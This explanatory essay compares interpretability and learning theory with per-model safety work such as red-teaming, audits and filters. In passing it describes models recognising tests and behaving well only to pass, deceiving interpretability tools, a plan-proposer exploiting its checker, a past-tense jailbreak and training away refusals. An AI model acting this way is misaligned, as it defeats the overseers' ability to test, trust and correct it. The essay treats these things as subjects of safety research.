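# General understanding of AI or making each system safe: which is the more robust route to AI safety?

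## The two routes and the meaning of "robust"

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and it has two broad strategies. General understanding is knowledge of how AI systems learn, represent information and make decisions that applies to many systems, including ones nobody has built yet. System-by-system safety is work to make one AI system safe and to show that it is. Most researchers want some of each but disagree over which deserves more weight. Those who favour general understanding often call it more "robust". The word has at least five meanings here, and which route is more robust depends on the meaning used.

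### How developers make an AI system

Programmers write ordinary software by hand. If a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, somebody wrote the code for tipping. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to contrast such software with chatbots. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of these AI systems as "grown more than they are built".

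What grows is a neural network, a very large mathematical function arranged in layers. Each layer holds many simple units, or neurons, and every connection between neurons has a strength, known as a weight or parameter. The largest networks have billions or trillions of weights. Text goes in as numbers, each layer transforms the numbers and passes them on, and out comes (in a language model) a probability for every word that might follow. At first the weights are random, so the predictions are worthless. Training improves them by a rule that fits on one line. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write it as

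θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights. A training run repeats this step many times, and t counts the steps. The loss, L, measures how badly the network does on the training examples. Its gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. The minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and the small number η sets the size of the step.

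*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the work of building an AI system into stages. In pre-training, a network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to a particular use. Developers adapt it in post-training. They may train it further on examples they have chosen, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can replace the human judge. Finally, the developer adds other software around the model, such as a chat window, web search tools,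 and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Some developers keep the model's weights (its parameters) on their own servers, while others publish them, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter.

No one ever writes down what the system will do. The developer chooses the data, the loss and the rewards, which only partly capture what the developer wants. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that training may reward a model for predicting the next word, while the company wants accurate and helpful answers. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend, and the training rule does not guarantee this.

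Reading the finished weights does not settle the matter either. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, intermediate value and training step, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity. A network spreads its concepts over many neurons, and Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers looked at single neurons in language models, the great majority responded to an incoherent mix of words and ideas. People still call these systems black boxes, which is right in the sense that someone can have all the numbers without understanding what they mean together. Developers therefore learn what a model does mainly by running it, and they see its behavior only on the inputs that somebody thought to try.

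### What each route includes

Much of general understanding comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Amodei describes an early result in which researchers found a neuron in an image network that responds to cars, and worked out that it does so by combining signals from wheel detectors in the lower part of the picture with other visual evidence. The most ambitious version of this research aims "to fully understand how neural networks work" (*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*).

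Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a network will learn from given data and training. Simon and colleagues argue that a real science of this kind is emerging. They point to networks simple enough to solve exactly, limiting cases such as networks of infinite width, and simple laws that describe performance as networks and datasets grow. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and learning theory to physics, because learning theorists look for laws of motion in the training process.

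Some questions need both routes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, raised one in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts that ran from March 2023 to February 2024. A developer can adjust the training recipe to try to make a deceptive model less likely. Hubinger said the adjustment may have a huge effect, but that this helps little if the developer can't tell whether it makes such a model more or less likely. Knowing the direction of the effect would count as general understanding in the full sense if it held across models.

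System-by-system safety is the work a developer does to make a particular model safe shortly before release and afterwards. The developer fine-tunes the model to refuse dangerous requests, pays people to attack it before release (red-teaming), tests it for particular dangerous abilities, puts filters around it and monitors its use. An audit examines one trained system for dangerous properties. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a growing problem for both audits and tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that the ability to distinguish tests from real use became more common in models during 2025.

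### Where the contrast comes from

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) is an early statement of the hope behind general understanding. In it, Evan Hubinger summarizes the views on artificial general intelligence of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, and warns that the summary is his own interpretation. By Hubinger's account, Olah saw machine learning as a field that advances by trial and error, in which researchers try techniques on a benchmark and keep whatever raises the score. He hoped better tools for looking inside networks might let engineers design models deliberately instead. Engineers would then know why a model works, which would also tell them more about how it can fail.

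Olah also expected a less direct benefit. If researchers came to expect at least a partial understanding of every model, they would start to worry about the parts that nobody understands. He compared this to building bridges. Someone who has only seen people make bridges by heaping up timber has no particular reason to fear a larger heap, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would find an unanalysed bridge alarming.

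However, Olah listed deliberate design second among the uses of interpretability. He listed auditing first, in which researchers look inside a trained model before deployment and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. So although people associate Olah with general understanding, the first use he listed concerns one system at a time.

Richard Ngo, another of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, distinguished science from engineering. Engineers, in his sense, try to build the most powerful AI systems in the shortest time, whether or not they understand what they have made. Science is work to understand machine learning systems, so that researchers can predict how the next leading model will behave and eventually learn how to build it safely. This distinction is close to the contrast between the two routes, but not identical. Ngo's engineers pursue power, whereas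 a team that red-teams a chatbot is doing engineering for the sake of safety. His science also includes the demanding task of predicting a model that does not exist yet, which much careful work on existing models never attempts. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a related argument for AI as a science.

Olah accepted that interpretability is probably dual-use, meaning that it helps make AI systems both safer and more capable. Ngo later went further, writing in *What just happened?* that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning.

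### Two distinctions mixed together

The choice between understanding AI in general and making each system safe conflates two questions: whether the work concerns many systems or one, and whether it produces knowledge or changes a system. The answers can be combined in four ways.

| | Many systems | One system |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowing** | Learning theory; ambitious mechanistic interpretability; a theorem that nobody has applied | An audit of one model, with or without interpretability tools; tests before a release |
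| **Intervening** | A training method that works on every model | Fine-tuning of one model; filters and monitoring for one product |

General understanding fills the upper left cell. System-by-system safety covers the whole right-hand column because it includes both making a system safe and showing that it is safe. It isn't settled which route the lower left cell belongs to, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

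Interpretability used to audit one model is hard to place in the table, because researchers developed the tools to work on many networks but an audit judges only one. Hubinger describes a practice exercise on Olah's team in which one researcher altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the alteration with interpretability tools alone, without looking at the network's mistakes. Amodei reports a later exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. Both exercises show that people can find a flaw that other people have planted, which is easier than finding one that arose in training. The method carries over to the next model, but the finding concerns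 one model and goes out of date with it, so the case belongs at the upper right of the table.

An entire research group can move from one cell of the table to another. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team now prefers work it can check on today's models. It draws on Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where activation steering, a simple technique that changes a network's internal values as it runs, did better than more complex methods. That study belongs in the lower right cell because the researchers used interpretability to alter one particular model.

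Developers could also use their understanding of a network to train it, by rewarding it for reaching its answers in a way that looks sound, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. Olah and his co-authors proposed this but recognized that the network might learn to look sound in the researchers' display while computing something else. Training a network this way can therefore undermine the understanding that the training relies on.

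A training method that works on every model, such as RLHF, goes at the lower left. It counts as general understanding only if somebody can say in advance what it will do to a system that does not exist yet. Developers found most of their training methods by trial and error, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, and a method can succeed on ten models in a row without anyone knowing why, or whether it will succeed on the eleventh. Where nobody can predict the result, each use of the method is system-by-system safety, and the developer has to check the result every time.

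The theorem that nobody has applied still sits at the upper left. It may be true of every network without changing any of them. This is common, since Simon and colleagues themselves say that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. To make anyone safer, somebody must turn the theorem into a method, and then developers must use it. Adoption is the share of developers who apply a known safety method. The case for general understanding is overstated if it counts the breadth of the knowledge but leaves out the need for a method and its adoption.

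### Five things "more robust" can mean

An engineer calls a structure robust if it keeps working when conditions change. The five senses below differ in what changes.

A safety measure may be robust in the sense that it holds against failures nobody foresaw. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard benchmarks as models that made fewer such errors. Developers usually guard against surprises by layering safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Layers help less against correlated failure, in which several systems or safeguards fail together from a shared cause. Even models from separate developers may share weaknesses, because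 they seem to process information in similar ways. General understanding of AI is not automatically better against unforeseen failures, because the theory that Simon and colleagues foresee favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case, and a dangerous surprise is likely to be rare.

A separate requirement is that a route keep working for new and more capable systems. Scott Garrabrant argued in *Robustness to Scale* (2018) that a design for safe AI should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's abilities change. In one of his examples, a designer gives an AI a goal and adds restrictions so that the best way to reach the goal has a side effect the designer wants. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions. Garrabrant also worried about designs in which one part of a system proposes plans and another checks them for faults.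 If the proposing part becomes much stronger than the checking part, it may produce plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. How often today's methods will fail in this way is a matter of judgement. The essay *returning to arc*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, gives a 20–30% chance that existing techniques will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

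The same question about scale applies to interpretability. Olah expected that, after an early stage of muddled concepts, networks would become easier to interpret as they approached human ability. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people. Hubinger thought this later decline in interpretability might come from relying on an unaided human reader, and that a human with AI assistance might do better.

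Under adversarial pressure, an opponent searches for a system's weak spots. Bengio and colleagues note that a user whose harmful request is refused can sometimes get an answer by rephrasing it in the past tense. Such tricks are called jailbreaks. Amodei observes that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, and he suggests that seeing inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. The opponent may also be the model itself. Olah's plan for audits works as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools. That kind of deception is a harder test, and a safeguard that stops hostile users has not been shown to withstand it.

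Ngo meant something different when he called the growth of knowledge robust. Asked how good scientific institutions would make AI safer, he said that he mostly tried not to make up answers, because the history of science "is just plans constantly failing" and people making discoveries by accident. In this sense, a choice is robust if it still helps when one's own plan is mistaken. Suppose a team maps part of a network to find deception, then learns that it had the wrong idea of what deception would look like. The team can still use the map, whereas a filter built against a threat that never arrives has little other use. Three other experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* shared the view that anything which improves society's understanding of the problem is robustly helpful. However, it is hard to compare a benefit that nobody can describe in advance with one that somebody can.

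Finally, a measure may fail when some developers do not cooperate. A company can train its open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else can download the model and train the refusals away, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A company that delays a release for further tests also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. If one unsafe system were enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety would depend on the least careful participant, which is known as a weakest-link problem. The danger would then depend largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm compared with preventing it, given similar resources.

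A route can be more robust in one of these senses and less robust in another. A filter that a company runs on its own servers may hold up well under adversarial pressure, because the company can watch for new tricks and respond to them, but it does nothing about a rival that installs no filter. A correct theory of what training produces would still apply to next year's models, while the filter may not, but it would be of little immediate use when a user finds a new jailbreak. A careless developer can also ignore the theory as easily as the filter. Later sections therefore name the sense of "robust" that each argument relies on.

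## The argument that general understanding is more robust

The argument for general understanding has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list in advance all the ways in which AI systems will fail.
2. A system's behaviour in tests does not settle its behaviour elsewhere, because networks that match on the training data can compute their answers differently.
3. Knowledge of the mechanisms inside networks carries over to new systems.
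4. Understanding therefore protects people in cases where a fix for one system does not.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. Richard Ngo holds that understanding helps in ways that nobody can predict. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defends the claim about tests at length. Evan Hubinger applies that claim to deception, which he thinks can only be ruled out by looking inside the model. Nate Soares, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), wrote that without some "science of artificial minds" the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI seemed quite dim to him.

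These writers make claims of different strength. Soares thinks that understanding is necessary for alignment, as does Pepin Lehalleur's group. Ngo's claim is weaker. When a colleague in an online exchange took him to mean that everyone dies unless people understand intelligence from first principles, he rejected that view. He said that research has to aim at something principled to be robustly positive, but that less principled work might still reduce the risk with some luck. If developers built a very capable AI system that stayed safe even though nobody had such an understanding, that would refute the claim that understanding is necessary, but not Ngo's claim.

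### What experts thought in 2023 and 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety* gives a rough idea of how common these views were a few years ago. Euan McLean asked 17 experts which research would most reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular answer, with six in favour and two against. Four people favoured black-box evaluations, which test only a model's outward behaviour. When McLean asked more broadly how a catastrophe might be averted, four people, including Ngo, favoured better understanding in general.

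The counts are low partly because of how McLean made them. A count of four means that at least four people raised the view, and the other 13 may not have discussed it. He picked people for variety, seniority and how easily he could reach them. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, was available.

Support for understanding also did not imply support for theory. Nine of the 17 thought the field leaned too heavily on abstract arguments about AI risk, and four of those nine made the same complaint about its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso thought past theory-only projects had not worked well and expected the same of current ones. Hubinger defended the older theoretical work because researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best work had since become empirical. Neel Nanda, whose team had not yet changed course,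 put mechanistic interpretability in the "big if true" category.

### Failures that nobody can foresee

The first premise is hard to dispute, since developers keep finding failures they did not expect. The difficulty is in showing that general understanding is therefore the more robust route.

Ngo argues from the history of science. Commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December 2025 post in which Nanda's team explained its change of direction, he objected to choosing research by its expected route to impact. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest, targeted work, and that anyone who expects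 such work to succeed should generally prefer it.

Newton and Darwin are weak evidence because Ngo chose them for their success. To know how often open-ended curiosity leads to useful discoveries, one would also have to count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing useful. And if nobody can predict what a line of research will discover, there is also no way to predict that the discovery will come before the AI systems it is needed for.

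Other protections also work without a complete list of failures. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that detecting dangerous uses of AI matters more than preventing them, partly because developers who watch a system in real use can notice new risks before these cause large-scale harm. The difficulty of foreseeing failures therefore supports monitoring as well as understanding, and counts mainly against relying on a fixed list of tests.

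Another objection is that most facts about a network may have nothing to do with safety. A model with a trillion weights has a vast number of true descriptions, and a researcher could spend a career studying how it handles French verbs without learning whether it is dangerous. Even researchers who understand the facts relevant to safety may not know how to build a safe network. Similarly, a physicist might explain why certain materials superconduct without knowing how to make one that is cheap to manufacture, while somebody else finds one by trying many compounds.

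Ngo accepts much of this. He regards "scientifically understanding deep learning" as too broad a goal, because he expects most work on optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights) to produce better optimisers and little else. One of his two proposed criteria for choosing research that helps with alignment is a focus on the worst case. Most machine learning research tries to raise average performance, whereas alignment researchers want to prevent rare and serious misbehaviour, which may occur mainly when a model could escape detection. Ngo compares this to computer security, which takes different skills from ordinary programming and tends to get done only when it is some team's main job.

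His other criterion is that research should study cognition rather than behaviour, a contrast he takes from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists should study only what animals and people observably do. Noam Chomsky objected that Skinner's account of language as learned responses to stimuli could not explain how people cope with an endless range of new sentences. Ngo thinks machine learning is now where psychology was in the 1950s. He argues that when a model behaves consistently across many different tasks, it is hard to predict what it will do next without some account of what goes on inside it. By these criteria, red-teaming has the right target but is limited to behaviour, while a search for the computation behind deception meets both.

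The criteria answer the objection that understanding is too vague a goal, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can foresee what knowledge will be good for. Anyone who ranks studying deception above studying French verbs is predicting which knowledge will be useful. Both positions can hold only if people can often pick a promising area without being able to predict what they will find in it. That seems plausible, but it also means that funders can ask interpretability researchers what they expect to achieve, as they would ask anyone else.

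### Equal scores, different computations

Suppose a developer trains two networks to tell cows from camels and tests them on 1,000 photographs, which show 490 cows on grass, 10 cows on sand, 490 camels on sand and 10 camels on grass. Both networks score 98%. The first uses the animal's shape and misclassifies 20 photographs in which something blocks the view. The second labels the animal a cow if the ground is green and a camel if it is sand, so it misclassifies the 10 cows on sand and the 10 camels on grass.

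The developer then connects both networks to a camera on a beach, where every animal stands on sand. The network that uses shape still labels about 98% of the animals correctly, but the one that uses colour labels every cow a camel.

The example is invented, but real image classifiers have a similar flaw. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a well-known finding that classifiers recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach, as an example of "shortcut learning", in which a network learns a misleading correlation instead of the intended concept. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss the general problem as underspecification. The training data do not determine a single solution, because many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss, and some of them solve the task in quite different ways. They argue that differences in behaviour outside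 the training data come from differences in the network's internal algorithms and representations. Anyone who wants to know how a network will behave in new situations must therefore study what it has learned as well as its scores.

In the case of the cows, however, the developer could have found the flaw without interpretability. All 20 photographs with an unusual background were in the test set, and the second network failed every one, so a list of its mistakes would have revealed the flaw. A larger test with the backgrounds swapped would have revealed it too. But the developer has to suspect that the background matters before swapping it. A general-purpose assistant could rely on any number of misleading cues, and nobody can vary them all. One possible cue is whether the model is being tested. If the model can recognise tests, the developer would need to swap the test for real use, which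 is very hard to do safely.

More training data would help, but perhaps less than one would expect. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues explain why with singular learning theory, a mathematical framework developed by Sumio Watanabe. It describes Bayesian learning, in which every setting of the weights has a probability that changes as examples come in. Compare a simple solution U, such as going by colour, with a complex but more accurate solution V. After n examples, if one keeps only the main terms, their probabilities satisfy

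log(P_U / P_V) ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) log n − (L_U − L_V) n

Here L is a solution's average loss, and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. A simple solution has a low λ because many nearby settings of the weights work about as well. The first term on the right favours the simple solution and grows slowly, with the logarithm of n. The second favours the accurate solution and grows in proportion to n. So the accurate solution wins in the end, but the simple one is more probable for as long as

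n / log n < (λ_V − λ_U) / (L_U − L_V)

If, as a made-up example, the simple solution's λ is lower by 10 and its average loss is higher by 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and the simple solution remains preferred until about 9,100 examples. If the difference in loss is only 0.005, it remains preferred until about 19,800. A shortcut that rarely fails in training adds little to the loss, so removing it takes far more data. Testers are also least likely to notice these shortcuts.

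The paper concludes from this that training might end at a simplified version of the intended behaviour, even if the training data specified that behaviour perfectly and the aligned solution had the lowest loss of all. Strictly, the result applies to Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. The paper cites an experiment on small networks in which gradient descent moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one, much as the formula would suggest. In that experiment, though, the simpler solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised its examples. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to expect simplifications of what developers intend, but it does not show that the simplifications will be harmful.

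### Can only a look inside rule out deception?

Underspecification matters most in the case of deception. A model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims may give the same answers in every test as one that behaves well in order to pass. Hubinger concluded that mechanistic interpretability is the only way to rule deception out completely, and he found it hard to imagine success without it "unless we just get lucky".

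Tests cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers in all of them, but it does not follow that interpretability can. Barak suspects that the algorithms inside networks are inherently messy. If so, any description that holds 99.999% of the time will be too complicated for people to follow. He thinks reliability matters more for safety than interpretability, which he would use mainly as a diagnostic tool, for example to check which of two training methods leads to more deception.

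Nanda has also settled for less than certainty. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, reports the hope that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people get by, if other techniques fill the gaps. On those figures, the tools would miss about one in five occurrences of a concept. They would still be a useful layer of defence, but a model could hide a good deal in what they missed. In McLean's interviews, Ajeya Cotra thought black-box evaluations might provide up to 85% of what is needed. She thought interpretability might provide all of it if researchers made breakthroughs, but she doubted there was time. Hubinger's claim is best read as being about what certainty would require, and people may have to act without it.

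### Can people secure a property without knowing the details?

Barak's main objection is that people already align complex systems that nobody fully understands, such as companies and large software applications, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. A customer can rely on a bank without knowing how its departments work. Similarly, developers might be able to make an AI system comply with its specification without explaining each computation inside it.

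But a bank, unlike a neural network, consists of people, and its customers have known people all their lives. They have a fair idea of what bankers want and what would tempt them, and courts can punish bankers who cheat. Nobody has comparable experience of AI systems with real power. Soares illustrates this with a country that is considering making a man called Bob its dictator. As a trial, the citizens could make Bob pretend dictator of a town and watch how he behaves. But he would know that his neighbours could still overpower him. He would face a different choice once he commanded the army, so his good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do then.

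Barak would agree that this is a problem. He describes alignment as doing the right thing even outside the training distribution, and admits that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system comply reliably when adversaries supply part of its input. So his proposal depends on future research about as much as Hubinger's does.

Barak's objection also applies more to detailed accounts of a network's parts than to other kinds of understanding. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, because physicists found a law that relates pressure, volume and temperature. That law is a form of general understanding, even though it leaves out the details. If researchers found a similar law for when networks comply with their specifications, Barak would be right that safety does not need a full account of the parts, but the law itself would count as general understanding.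 Learning theorists hope to find laws of this kind.

### Does the knowledge carry over?

General understanding is more robust to new systems only if the knowledge still applies to them. For interpretability, this requires assuming, among other things, that networks contain something people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend what they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, which holds that networks contain implicit explanations researchers can extract. Nguyen is more doubtful, because some networks may have no short description that a person could follow.

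The other assumption is that different networks contain similar structures. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that large models might be easier to interpret than small ones, because extra capacity may let them converge on simpler, shared structures. They concede that it may be impossible to understand models as well as safety requires. In reply to people who think the project hopeless, they quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star would seem less accessible to science than any other region of the universe. Physicists did work out what happens inside stars, but the example shows only that some unpromising problems turn out to be soluble.

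Some knowledge of this kind has already carried over from one kind of network to another. Researchers found that language models built as transformers, the usual design, contain "induction heads", components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, this discovery led to better state space models, which have a different design. It made the new models more capable, though, and engineers can get a useful design idea from a mechanism without showing that it always holds, whereas a safety guarantee would need much more evidence.

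Nguyen compares deep learning with physics, where the same gravity pulls an apple to the ground and keeps the Moon in orbit. Few theories of deep learning apply so far beyond the cases they were based on. The best examples are the laws that relate performance to scale and the theory of very wide networks, which helps engineers choose training settings for larger models. Neither predicts what a model will do when it has a chance to deceive its developers.

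Even a theory with an excellent record can fail in new conditions. Soares gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made superb predictions for two centuries. An engineer who used it to send a spacecraft to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares expects the same difficulty with a theory of how AI systems think. Researchers could test it in the laboratory, but its first real test would come when an AI system could take power, and the theory would have to be right by then.

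This makes Soares an unusual supporter of general understanding. He thinks a science of AI is necessary, but he expects it to make AI more powerful before it makes it safe, and he would rather stop and look for another route. General understanding still has one advantage over the alternative, despite his point about Newton. Unlike a patch that worked on the last model for unknown reasons, a good theory gives people some reason to expect that it will hold for the next system, and often some idea of where it might break down.

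Soares also argues that theory could help even if engineers never turned it into a training method. He imagines regulators who must decide which companies may build more powerful systems. One company says that its AI rarely uses bad language, another that its tests show no ability to deceive, and a third that its AI behaves submissively. Without a mature science, he argues, the regulators have no way to tell a real solution from a false one. If several teams had competing theories that had already predicted surprising facts about existing models, the regulators could at least ask which theory scientists trusted. General understanding would then help people judge many systems at once, including those made by companies they had no reason to trust.

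### What the history of technology supports

The most obvious objection to the argument is that AI developers have come this far by trial and error, with very little theory. Nguyen thinks alignment is different because it concerns what a system must not do as well as what it can do, and good benchmark scores cannot establish that a powerful system will never do something catastrophic. Both sides cite older technologies when arguing over whether safety can be achieved the same way as capability.

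Critics of Soares point out that people built aircraft before the science of flight was finished, but the Wright brothers are a poor example of doing without understanding. According to a history quoted in the discussion of Soares's essay, by early 1902 they had the most accurate and complete aerodynamic data in the world. They used it to design a new glider with longer, narrower wings and a movable rudder, and flew it for more than 650 feet. It was the first aircraft that a pilot could control in all three directions of rotation. The Wrights had no complete theory of airflow, but they had measured what they needed to know, and they could steer before they added an engine. Their success supports targeted, practical research of the kind that Nanda's team now favours, rather than building first and learning to steer afterwards.

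Aviation later became extremely safe, and Barak gives a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million commercial flights. He notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100. This is good evidence that patient work on safety can succeed, but it can't show that theory is unnecessary, because aircraft designers had a well-developed science of flight for most of that time. They could also learn from each crash. Barak doubts that AI developers will have 50 years, and observes that "landed safely" is a much simpler measure of success than any available for a general-purpose AI.

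Medicine is a better example for people who doubt that theory is necessary. As Nguyen remarks, doctors often get reliable results when they only partly understand the mechanisms. This works because human bodies are much alike. A drug that helped thousands of patients in a trial will probably help the next patient, even if nobody knows how it works. But AI developers release new models every few months, and each may differ from the last in ways that matter. Trial and error is a reasonable method for a model that stays the same and has many users, but results from one model are a weaker guide to its successor.

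*You Are What You Eat* uses steam engines as its main example. The Industrial Revolution began with practical tinkering. As Ngo says in AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), no one yet had a precise concept of energy. Engineers then ran steam engines at ever higher pressures and temperatures. Fatal accidents followed, the British and French governments investigated, and a deeper theory of heat became necessary for safety. The paper predicts that AI safety will also require deeper theory as developers push AI further from familiar conditions.

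The example does show that people can build things their practical knowledge doesn't cover. But the theory came only after accidents that killed some people and left everyone else able to learn from them. If early AI disasters are of that size, developers can tinker first and understand later, as the engine builders did. But they need the understanding beforehand if the first serious failure could be irreversible, and steam engines offer no precedent for that. The disagreement over the analogy is therefore largely about how bad the first disaster would be.

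Nuclear power comes closer to a precedent. Physicists understood chain reactions before they built a reactor, and Pepin Lehalleur's group argues that modern plants could not run safely without that theory. But reactor designers chose each part and knew what it was for, whereas nobody chooses the algorithms inside a neural network. Theory alone also did not protect people. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, physicists had understood chain reactions for more than 40 years, but the plant had a dangerous design and its operators ran it dangerously.

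## What interpretability and learning theory have shown so far

Experiments, unlike analogies to steam engines and reactors, can settle whether knowledge of neural networks carries over to new ones. Researchers take a finding from some models, use it to predict something about a model that nobody has examined, and then check the prediction. By the end of 2026, they had done this convincingly for small networks trained on artificial data, but with only partial success for large language models. No theory had yet predicted whether a new model would be dangerous.

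### How researchers look inside a network

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Most interpretability research on language models is about what information the activations contain and whether the model uses it.

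The simplest tool is a linear probe. To build one for harmful intent, a researcher records a model's activations for some harmful and harmless requests, then fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. To learn whether the rest of the network uses it, the researcher has to intervene, for example by deleting one component's output or steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations), and see how the answers change.

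A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find a model's concepts without a list of them. On one common explanation for the jumbled responses of single neurons, a network has more concepts than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a pattern of activity across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites the activations x as a sum

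x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Each d is a direction, usually called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. The autoencoder may have many thousands of features, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only a few are active at any point. A researcher reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "Python code that opens files".

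A feature's label is a hypothesis. In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that a feature can have a clear meaning to people and still play no part in the model's later computation. The autoencoder may also reproduce the activations well using a different method from the model's.

### A shape that theory predicted in advance

Simplex, a research organisation founded by the neuroscientist Adam Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers, starts with theory instead. Shai told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that interpretability researchers often wonder whether their findings apply to situations they did not test. He and Riechers ask what any system must keep track of to predict a sequence as well as possible.

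Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1), and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. Say the first digit is a 1. It is either the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives a two-thirds chance that the random digit comes next and a one-third chance that the fixed 0 does. If the next digit is also a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit, and the observer is certain that a 0 will follow.

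In general, the observer's probabilities η change after each symbol x according to

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**)

Here T(x) is a table of the chances that the machine prints x while moving from one hidden state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one.

With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The points that can arise form a shape that depends only on the machine. For a process called Mess3, the shape is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) calculated this shape and trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They then used linear regression to find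 the two-dimensional plane in its 64-dimensional residual stream that best matched the calculated probabilities. The activations in that plane formed the fractal.

Regression on this many dimensions could produce a match by chance, so the researchers ran controls. They fitted the plane on 20% of the data, and the fractal also appeared in the other 80%. When they kept the same target shape but shuffled which point belonged to which input, the activations collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also absent early in training and emerged gradually.

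A second experiment tested whether the network represents more than it needs to predict the next symbol. In the example above, an observer who has read a 1 and then a 0 and an observer who has read nothing both expect either digit next with equal chance, but they have different expectations about the digits after that. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the calculated beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match). The match with the next-symbol predictions was much weaker (0.31). This time the geometry was spread across several layers and missing from the last one. The theory allows this because the last layer only has to output the next symbol.

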